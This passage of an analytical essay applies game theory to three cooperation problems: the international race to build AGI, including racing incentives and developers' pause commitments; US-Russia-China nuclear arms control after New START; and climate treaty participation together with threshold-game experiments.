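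How likely a disaster must be before restraint makes sense depends on how bad it would be compared with winning. The commentator Hunter Ash claimed that the chance of doom would have to be well above 50 per cent. He argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building an uncontrollable AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, replies that if the rival pauses, building beats pausing only when the chance of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* the harm from doom. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

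The essay also shows that this threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, although fear of losing does raise the trust a country needs before it pauses. The figure of nine is only an example. A reader pointed out that a leader who expects AI to defeat ageing might value winning very highly. If doom were then only twice as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

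Abraham and colleagues also model countries choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far off, because the benefits countries get from AI in the meantime count for more. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating brings a net gain of 10 if AGI arrives. Suppose that in each round without AGI, a country earns 2 more by keeping to the slow pace than by cheating. Keeping to the slow pace is then better if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but cheating is better if the chance is 50 per cent. The incentive to keep an agreement therefore weakens as AGI approaches, when the agreement matters most.

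Another RAND work, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that risks that build up during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### Which assumptions decide the result?

Tan explains the disagreement by timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan describes rivals already in one, each assuming the other will continue. But restraint is also possible under Tan's own payoffs. Each side gets 0 if neither deploys, so a developer certain that its rival would never deploy would compare that 0 with the −12 from deploying alone and choose to wait. The cancellation appears only because Tan assumes that someone will deploy in any case. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but inside the suicide region, changing what each side expects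 of the other is enough.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argued that countries were not yet racing, since governments had invested little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. This argument is less convincing for companies, which now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute and watch each other's releases closely. But a company makes a new decision about whether to train each model, so an agreement that was out of reach for one generation of models could still cover the next.

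Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything. In the numerical example, if the loser kept 40 per cent of the prize, the prize would have to be worth 50 rather than 10 before a developer deployed early. With an equal split, nobody would gain by being first. Tan's proposals for sharing the prize and making developers liable build on this. In the RAND model, a narrower gap between first and second place has a similar effect.

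People who expect the winner to take everything usually expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first AGI would provide one. An advanced system might overwhelm a country with today's AI but not one whose own system is a few months behind. Rivals can also steal a model, imitate it by training on its answers, or sabotage the data centre that runs it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop a determined effort by a powerful state.

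The short lag of open-weight models supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, because it suggests that leads in AI are small. But AI that improves itself could turn a three-month lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid improvement would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then nobody would have the advantage. That seems right, but it weakens the case for expecting to win more than it weakens the fear of losing, which may be the stronger motive.

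The most important assumption is that one side cannot reduce the danger by waiting alone. In Tan's model, safety research makes safe AGI more likely over time, but if only one developer waits, its rival still deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. In the RAND model, one accelerating country does all the damage and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this might be wrong. Suppose one accelerating country creates a shared harm of 30 and two create a harm of 60. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 10 by holding back and 0 by accelerating too. Holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma.

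In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a second racer can add danger, because a leader with a rival close behind gives up precautions it would otherwise keep. In practice, whether another racer adds danger probably depends on how many others are racing. If one of two racers drops out, the other can slow down, but if one of seven does, the remaining six are as close together as before.

In these models, information can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the players learn. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Abraham and colleagues argue that countries need verification, a way to check whether a rival is keeping to the slow pace. Tan describes monitoring as having both effects. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time for safety work, but a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may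 rush out an unsafe system first. Inspectors would find it hard to confirm that a country was keeping an agreement without also revealing how close it was to AGI, so a verification scheme would have to deal with both effects.

### The case against racing, and the strongest reply

Besides pointing to the prize, supporters of racing argue that AGI would cure diseases and raise incomes, so every year of delay would postpone those benefits. They also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI progress would slow safety research as well. Many American officials and executives believe that an authoritarian government would build AGI first if American developers stopped racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

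Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that these premises count against the conclusion. If AGI's more powerful successors would give one country a decisive military advantage, and if states care most about survival, then a race invites an attack by the losing side. They argue that a race also makes a loss of control over AI more likely and threatens liberal democracy in the winning country. They therefore regard the race as a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma.

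Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interest. Winning would be dangerous even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI act as its designers intend, though supporters of a race tend to assume otherwise. The owners of aligned AGI could misuse it, a rival could start a war to prevent it, a series of disruptions could overwhelm society, or people could gradually hand over power to machines under competitive pressure. Governments would need laws and treaties to deal with these dangers, and neither can be hurried much. Racing could also upset nuclear deterrence. If AI could locate missile submarines, or if a government merely feared that it could, a first strike would look more feasible and nuclear forces would move closer to hair-trigger alert.

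Racing can undermine safety research, even if that research needs progress at the frontier, as some argue. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling too far behind.

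They sum up their case with a series of payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring domination. Finally, they raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation has benefits of its own, which makes the game a stag hunt.

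The long list of dangers changes these tables less than one would expect. Cutting the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone still yields 4, and a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The argument would be stronger if the dangers also lowered the payoff for racing alone, as they do in the RAND model, since a lone racer can lose control of its AI too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself.

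The best reply is that pausing alone could make things worse. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* cites "a collective action problem" as the reason. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

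A hypothetical example shows when the reply is sound. A careful developer and its rival are equally likely to build AGI first. The careful developer's AGI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the rival's would have a 20 per cent chance. If both race, the overall risk is 15 per cent. If the careful developer withdraws, the risk rises to 20 per cent, unless the rival uses the extra time to take more care. Withdrawing makes the world safer only if it brings the rival's risk below 15 per cent. That much improvement seems unlikely with several other companies close behind, so the reply is a good argument against pausing alone today.

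This argument is weaker as a defence of racing in general, because it depends on the developer really being more careful than its rivals, which every developer is inclined to believe about itself. It also gives no reason to refuse a pause that binds the others too. Anthropic accepts part of this, since its policy now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

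Dropping a promise to pause can also make rivals less willing to hold back. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favourably, partly because it requires regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* still warns that the company is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers may use the change as an excuse. In terms of the RAND game, each abandoned promise lowers *p*, the chance that a rival will hold back, so the danger must be greater for restraint to be worthwhile.

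## Why do nuclear-armed states keep arsenals that endanger them too?

Nuclear-armed states know that a war fought with their weapons could destroy their own countries, but each keeps its arsenal largely because it fears what others could do if it disarmed. Unlike AI developers, who are competing to build something that nobody has yet, these states must decide whether to give up something they already have. Whether keeping the weapons is a failure of cooperation depends on whether the weapons prevent wars, and political scientists disagree about this.

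### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz called the underlying problem the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), he wrote that groups living side by side without a common authority have to worry about attack. Each gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure, so they gather power too. This can happen even if nobody wants a war.

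*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example from a 1903 British army memo about building a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. The memo's writer reasoned that Britain would gain if it built alone and be much worse off if only Russia built. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and be no safer. He concluded that Britain should build, without considering that both countries could choose not to.

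According to Jervis, one of the two things that determine how severe the security dilemma is is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If defenders have it, a state might need to spend only half as much as its rival to offset the rival's new forces. When the rival spends 100, the state spends 50, the rival responds with 25, and their combined spending levels off near 200. If attackers have the advantage and offsetting each unit takes one and a half units, the responses grow to 150, 225 and so on, and the race has no natural end.

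The other is whether forces for defence look different from forces for attack. In the example, the rival responds to the 50 only because those forces might be used against it. If the state had spent the money on fixed fortifications, which cannot cross a border, the rival would have had little reason to respond. Few weapons are so easy to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that it depends on which end of the weapon you are looking at. Jervis thought this went too far, since heavy mobile guns, for example, are plainly more useful to an attacker. He combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

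| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can all be fairly secure |
| Forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; others get some warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

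Beliefs matter as well as technology. In 1914 European governments hurried to strike first because they thought attackers had the advantage, although trenches and machine guns favored defenders.

No state can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, but attacking makes no sense if the victim has a second-strike capability, meaning it can still destroy the attacker with the weapons it has left. Jervis argued that when both sides have this capability, the effect is the same as if defenders had the advantage. Neither side gains by striking first, and neither has to match every weapon the other builds.

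The usual meanings of offence and defence are then reversed. A shield over a state's cities is threatening because the state could attack and then avoid retaliation by shooting down its enemy's remaining missiles. Missiles that can destroy other missiles in their silos are threatening for the same reason, especially if each carries several warheads. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy all of the enemy's. If each carries ten, 20 missiles are enough, and both sides have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Missiles on submarines are the safest kind, because they are hard to find and do little to help find other submarines.

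On this logic, the superpowers could have stopped at a few hundred well-hidden weapons each. Jervis considered two objections. A smaller arsenal might look weak to allies and rivals, and a government with more weapons might hope to win a limited nuclear war by wearing the other side down. He answered the first by arguing that superiority helps in bargaining mainly when both sides believe it does. This seems right, but it also means one government's belief in superiority can be enough to keep the other building weapons.

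### What arsenals give their owners and impose on others

The main benefit of an arsenal is deterrence, since few governments would invade a country that might respond with nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states also gain status and bargaining power. North Korea is poor and isolated, yet its leader met a sitting American president three times in 2018 and 2019, which would have been very unlikely without a nuclear programme.

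The owner of an arsenal gets most of these benefits but bears only part of the danger, so the arsenal creates an externality. One danger is an accident or a false alarm. In November 1979 a training scenario got into a live American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack, which officers ruled out by checking the satellites and radars. Another danger is that a smaller war could escalate. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though SIPRI notes that both governments took steps to limit the conflict.

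Countries far from the fighting might suffer most from nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, mostly by famine, and that one between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion. These figures are disputed because other modellers expect far less soot to reach the upper atmosphere.

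### Is disarmament a public good?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons had kept the peace and that their slow spread to more countries might be welcome. Leaders can persuade themselves that they will win a conventional war quickly and with few losses, but they can't believe that about a war in which even a few enemy warheads would destroy their largest cities. Waltz added that a small arsenal deters nearly as well as a large one, because an attacker need only fear that some of the weapons will survive.

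Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that military organisations control the weapons and do not behave like a single careful person. They follow routines, hide mistakes and sometimes favour preventive war. Sagan found that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American air base went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile while crews were fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles there. The Soviet Union could have mistaken the test for an attack.

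If Waltz is right, nuclear weapons keep the peace between great powers, so complete disarmament would not be a public good. States that keep their arsenals would instead be providing one, at some risk to everyone. If Sagan is right, each nuclear-armed state adds to a shared danger, and all of them might be safer if they disarmed together.

For Waltz's case to hold, nuclear weapons must reduce the likelihood of war by a larger factor than they increase its death toll. Suppose that without them the chance of a great-power war would be 2 per cent a year and such a war would kill 50 million people, for an expected one million deaths a year. If a nuclear war would kill two billion, the weapons would save lives on average only if they cut the chance of war to below 0.05 per cent a year, a fortieth of what it would be without them.

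Eighty years without a nuclear war between great powers cannot show that the risk is so low. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 45 per cent chance of avoiding it for that long. But the example also makes disarmament look better than it should, because it assumes that the warring countries would not rebuild their weapons. If several states in a disarmed world could make a bomb within months, each might be tempted to rebuild first. That is a good reason to doubt that quick abolition would be safe, but not to keep thousands of warheads. Even on Waltz's view, both superpowers could have cut most of their weapons without losing anything they needed.

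### How two rivals agreed to cut

They eventually did. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet, and the total has since fallen by more than four-fifths, to just over 12,000. Three treaties mark the main stages:

| Treaty | In force | Limits | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed and monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country |
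| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, under agreed counting rules | Exchanges of data, including from missile tests, and many kinds of site visit |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all | Up to 18 visits a year, regular data exchanges and notices of movements |

Under the INF treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of weapons, nearly 2,700 missiles, by 1991. New START let inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads, whereas START I had mostly assumed a fixed number for each type. New START's count was still inexact because it treated every bomber as carrying one warhead. This is why SIPRI's estimates of deployed warheads for the United States and Russia are both above the 1,550 limit the two countries accepted.

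These bargains were easier to keep than most agreements between enemies. The two arsenals were similar in size, so equal limits looked fair. Each side also had enough submarines and spare warheads to retaliate even if the other cheated. If Moscow had hidden 200 extra warheads, it still could not have prevented American retaliation, and Washington would have had time to notice and respond. Inspections helped each side detect cheating sooner. Jervis described this as the best setting for cooperation, in which a state loses little if the other cheats but both lose a lot if the agreement collapses.

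The treaties were not the only reason arsenals shrank. None of them limited warheads in storage, and the Cold War was ending as the first cuts began. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days with similar cuts, without a treaty or inspectors. Once each leader expected restraint from the other, they behaved like players in a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

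### How the bargains came apart

The INF treaty ended first, in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Russia denied the accusation. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, was free to build hundreds of missiles of the same kind.

The United States and Russia extended New START once, in 2021, but Russia suspended its part in the inspections two years later. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump first called this a good idea, but according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026), the United States had not formally replied when the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead. Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New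 START* (2026) reported that American opponents of an extension argued that the old limits left too few weapons to deter both Russia and China.

No binding limit has replaced the treaty. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal promise to respect its limits for six months. The Kremlin confirmed this, but American officials did not. Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Such a conditional promise is hard to rely on without inspections. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, warns that without the treaty's information exchanges, each side is more likely to plan for the worst.

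In September, Putin's spokesman complained that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Three weeks later, Russia's deputy foreign minister said he saw no basis for resuming dialogue with Washington on strategic stability (Vedomosti, 2026, *Рябков*).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the same sentence about nuclear war 41 years earlier, in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless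 peace declaration*, 2026).

The three governments had promised more in 2022, when they, Britain and France named a world without nuclear weapons as their goal. Those five have held a regular nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), so another dialogue is weak evidence of progress. A narrower agreement may be possible. Before the summit, the three countries were reportedly discussing a shared commitment to restrict the use of AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026).

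The nuclear powers have done little to fulfil their disarmament pledge in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of them has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has not changed their policies. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda. SIPRI expects the total, which includes retired warheads, to start rising too, because dismantlement is slowing while new deployments speed up.

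### Why three is harder than two

China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. SIPRI reports that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos and could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, China's stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of either country's today.

The United States wants China in the next treaty. China refuses for now, arguing that the United States and Russia must cut their far larger arsenals first. No simple formula would satisfy all three. If New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads applied to each country, China could deploy about 1,500 more. If all three cut by the same percentage, China would have to accept a permanently smaller arsenal than the others. Any such treaty would also require China to admit inspectors, and a country with few missiles has more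 to lose by showing where they are.

Parity becomes a problem with three nuclear powers. Suppose the United States and Russia each deploy 1,500 warheads and China deploys 500. The United States wants to match the other two combined, while Russia wants to match the United States.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| United States matches both rivals | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
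| Russia matches the United States | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| United States matches both again | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |

Each round adds 500 warheads to both large arsenals, although China adds none. The two aims are compatible only if China has no warheads at all. If each of the three insisted on matching the other two combined, all three could succeed only by having no warheads. Russia has a similar complaint about British and French weapons, which it counts on the American side.

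Even before nuclear weapons, states that armed for their own security could threaten their neighbours. Before 1914 Germany feared a war against France and Russia together, but an army strong enough to beat both would have let it dominate either one alone. Jervis concluded that even wise German leaders could hardly have made their country very secure without alarming its neighbours. An American arsenal large enough to counter Russia and China combined would alarm each of them for the same reason.

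This arithmetic doesn't apply to a state that only wants to be able to retaliate. If 200 surviving warheads are enough to deter anyone, and at least half of an arsenal would survive even a joint attack, then 400 are enough whether there are two nuclear powers or three. The number of rivals matters when a government also wants to be able to destroy their weapons. If American planners aim two warheads at each silo, 300 new Chinese silos would give them a reason to ask for 600 more warheads. Three-sided arms control would be much easier if the governments stopped trying to be able to destroy each other's weapons, but for decades the United States has planned to strike enemy nuclear forces, and it shows no sign of stopping.

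The Arms Control Association proposes that the five powers first freeze the size of their forces and put no extra warheads on existing missiles. A freeze would avoid an argument over the right ratio, though China would have to stop at about a sixth of the American stockpile. Adding stored warheads to missiles is one of the quickest ways to expand, and Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, told the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began a race to add them. The promise not to add warheads would also be the hardest to check. Countries can use satellites to count silos and submarines, so a freeze on launchers could start without inspectors, but a freeze on warheads could not be trusted for long without inspections.

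## Why do countries cut emissions less than they would all prefer?

The main problem for climate treaties is free riding, because a country benefits from other countries' cuts even if it makes none itself. A treaty could solve this if enough countries joined, but nobody can make them join. Climate treaties depend less on inspectors than arms control does, since governments can check each other's emissions far more easily than their warheads.

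### A treaty that only four countries join

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a model to work out how many countries would join a treaty to cut emissions if each looked after its own interests. The countries are identical, and each either cuts emissions or doesn't. Suppose there are 100 of them. A country that cuts gives up 3.5 and provides every country, including itself, with a benefit of 1. A country acting alone therefore loses 2.5 by cutting, whatever the others do. Without a treaty, nobody cuts and everyone gets 0, although each would get 96.5 if all 100 cut.

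In the model, countries first decide whether to join the group. The members then choose whatever is best for them as a group, while outsiders decide separately and never cut emissions. Members benefit from cutting only if there are at least four of them, because each then gains more from the group's cuts than it spends on its own.

| Members | Do the members cut? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
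|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No, since each would lose 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.5 | 5 |
| 100 | Yes | 96.5 | – |

A treaty of four countries is stable because if one member leaves, the other three stop cutting and the leaver's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it would get 1.5 inside and already gets 4 outside. For the same reason, one member of a five-country treaty would leave, since the other four would keep cutting. Under the four-country treaty, the 100 countries get 386 in total, about 4 per cent of the 9,650 they could have had. Outsiders get eight times as much as members, so each country hopes that four others will join, which makes joining the treaty a game of chicken even though cutting emissions is a prisoner's dilemma.

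All 100 countries could instead sign a treaty under which everyone stops cutting if anyone quits, which would deter quitting if countries believed the threat. But once a country had quit, the other 99 would get 95.5 each by continuing to cut and 0 by stopping as threatened, so they would keep cutting. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the countries that have to carry it out would not all prefer to drop it. With these figures, no more than four countries could sustain full cooperation under that test, even if they played the game repeatedly.

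Raising the cost of a cut makes the treaty larger but less worthwhile:

| Cost of a cut | Members | Payoff to each if all cut | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 96.5 | 4% |
| 49.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 50% |
| 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100% |

When a cut costs 99.5, all countries join because the treaty would end if any one of them left, but they gain little from it. Barrett concluded that the world's roughly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

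Scholars disagree about whether treaties need penalties. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that countries mostly comply without them, out of respect for the rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties require little. Barrett assumed that countries keep every promise they sign. With the figures above, the treaty still has only four members, because no rule obliges a country to sign. Making a climate treaty "legally binding" therefore doesn't solve the larger problem of getting countries to join.

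The number four is not a forecast, because real countries differ enormously in size. A country as large as China probably keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts than an average country does. Governments can also choose how much to cut, and a treaty that asks for less may attract more members. Barrett acknowledged that treating countries as identical was a simplification, and he said little about partial cooperation. The reason for the shortfall probably still holds despite these complications: once a treaty has enough members to keep going, the next country does better outside it.

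### How a known threshold would help

In that model, each cut does the same amount of good. Cooperation is easier when everyone knows the threshold at which a catastrophe, such as the loss of a polar ice sheet, would begin. Barrett's lecture slides, *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, show why with a ten-player game. Each player can buy up to ten machines at 10p and ten more at £1, and every machine bought gives each player 5p. Players keep what they do not spend, plus £20 that they cannot spend. They end up with £31 each if nobody buys anything and £35 each if everybody buys all the cheap machines. But a cheap machine returns only 5p of its 10p price to its buyer, so each player does best by buying none, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

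Now suppose a catastrophe will cost every player £15 unless the group buys at least 150 machines. If nobody buys any, each player gets £16. If the other nine buy 15 each, the tenth player can expect:

| The tenth player buys | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 machines | £32.50 | £25.00 |
| 14 machines | £18.45 | £25.80 |

When the players know the threshold, a player who buys one machine too few saves £1 but triggers a loss of £15. Each player therefore does best by buying 15 if the others do too, and they need only agree on who buys what. This is a coordination game, in which the threat of catastrophe is enough to make players keep the agreement.

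If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, buying one fewer machine raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This saves the player £1 and costs them 20p, made up of 15p in expected losses and 5p in lost benefits. But each of the other nine players also loses 20p, bringing the total loss to £2, so the group would be better off if the player bought the machine. The group would do best by buying 200 machines, which would give each player £30, but every player has a reason to buy fewer, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma.

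Uncertainty about the size of the disaster has no such effect. If the loss might be anything from £10 to £20, players who care only about their average payoff will act as if it were £15. Only uncertainty about the threshold matters. In this game, a player has reason to buy the last machine only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 machines, so a range of 145 to 155 would be narrow enough but 140 to 160 would not.

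Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, found the same sensitivity in a fuller model, in which cuts also reduce gradual warming. In one example with 20 countries and a known threshold of 600 units of cuts, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50, and a treaty can coordinate them to avoid it if that cost is at least 421. If the threshold might instead lie anywhere from 590 to 610, the cost that makes avoidance worthwhile rises only to 55, but the cost needed for a treaty to work jumps to 8,703. Slight uncertainty about the threshold therefore makes countries far less likely to avoid the catastrophe, even though it barely changes whether they should.

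Climate science is nowhere near that precise. Barrett cites an estimate that the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the concentration is already above 420. Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances when they are close to a threshold, so researchers may be able to detect one approaching. But by then the necessary cuts would be sudden and very expensive.

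The limits that governments have agreed on don't work like a known threshold. Negotiators chose the 1.5°C limit on warming, and nothing in particular happens at 1.51°C, although *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a later study using a threshold game, compares the game's all-or-nothing target with that limit. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose latest annual summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), warns that every further fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible change. So a government that emits slightly more has no reason to think that its own decision will cause the disaster.

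### What people did when they played

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran an influential experiment of this kind with groups of six students. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, each player started with €40 and gave €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds towards a group target of €120. Players kept their remaining money if the group reached the target; otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. Of the ten groups at each level of risk, five reached the target at 90 per cent, one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

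Only the groups that failed at 90 per cent risk missed an outcome that all their members would have preferred. At that risk, a player in a group that gives nothing expects to keep €4, while one in a group that gives €20 each keeps €20. At 50 per cent the two outcomes are worth the same on average, and at 10 per cent giving nothing is worth €36, so the players were right not to give. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail because the players have paid and may still lose the rest of their money.

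Barrett blamed the failures at 90 per cent on a rule against players talking to each other. If they had signed a treaty to give €20 each and one had pulled out, the other five could have given €84 between them, leaving the sixth to make up the missing €36 or face a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Either way, the sixth would expect to end up with €4 instead of €20, so nobody would want to pull out.

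Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) tested the effects of communication directly, along with those of inequality. They kept the same target and a 50 per cent risk, and ran four conditions with ten groups of six in each. The experimenters fixed the contributions for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, everyone gave €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three players gave €4 a round and the other three gave nothing, so those three began the fourth round with €12 more than the rest. In half of the groups, players could also announce how much they intended to give, without being bound by it.

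| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With ten groups per condition, the difference between five and seven could easily be chance. The larger effect in unequal groups is more convincing, and in the groups that succeeded, the richer players tended to catch up with what the poorer ones had already paid. But in *Resource heterogeneity*, where some players began with €20 and others with as much as €60, the poorer players contributed more than their share. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players in groups of 3, 7 or 11 could communicate only in a very simple way. This was enough to keep them contributing when their group had fallen behind, though larger groups succeeded less often.

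Communication is much less useful when nobody knows where the threshold is. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested four conditions, each with ten groups of ten people, who exchanged proposals and pledges before playing the machine game. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, even when they did not know how large the loss would be. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold got out of danger, and Barrett reports that only four reduced the chance of catastrophe at all, to between 80 and 93 per cent. This strongly supports the theory, since the players had the same money and the same average threshold in every condition.

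Barrett and Dannenberg later tested pledge and review, the method of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, in which countries announce their own contributions and others comment on them. The players, who knew only the range in which the threshold lay, set a common goal and then made individual pledges (Inside Climate News, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*). When a review was added, groups set higher targets and players pledged more, but they did not contribute more (Barrett 2016, *The Paris Agreement*). Targets were higher than pledges, which were higher than contributions.

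### Can students stand in for states?

In these experiments, people respond to incentives roughly as the theory predicts. But the experimenters set the payoffs, so the results cannot show that governments face the same incentives. A student knows exactly what a contribution costs and pays it personally, whereas a president may be out of office before the benefits arrive and may owe the election to a coal region. Some political scientists think this kind of domestic conflict holds climate policy back more than free riding does. States also deal with each other for decades on trade and security, which gives them ways to punish and reward each other that strangers in a laboratory lack.

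*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment with 630 students at five German universities. Students played in groups of six, in groups of eighteen, or through elected representatives, with 15 groups in each condition. Voters tended to pick selfish representatives, who gave little and held out until fairer players made up nearly all of the shortfall. If governments behave like these representatives, experiments with individual players may understate how hard countries bargain over who pays.

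The student games are therefore most useful for comparisons, such as how otherwise similar groups behave when the threshold is known and when it is uncertain. A success rate of five in ten in these games can't be used to estimate how likely 200 governments are to succeed.

### Kyoto, Paris and Antalya

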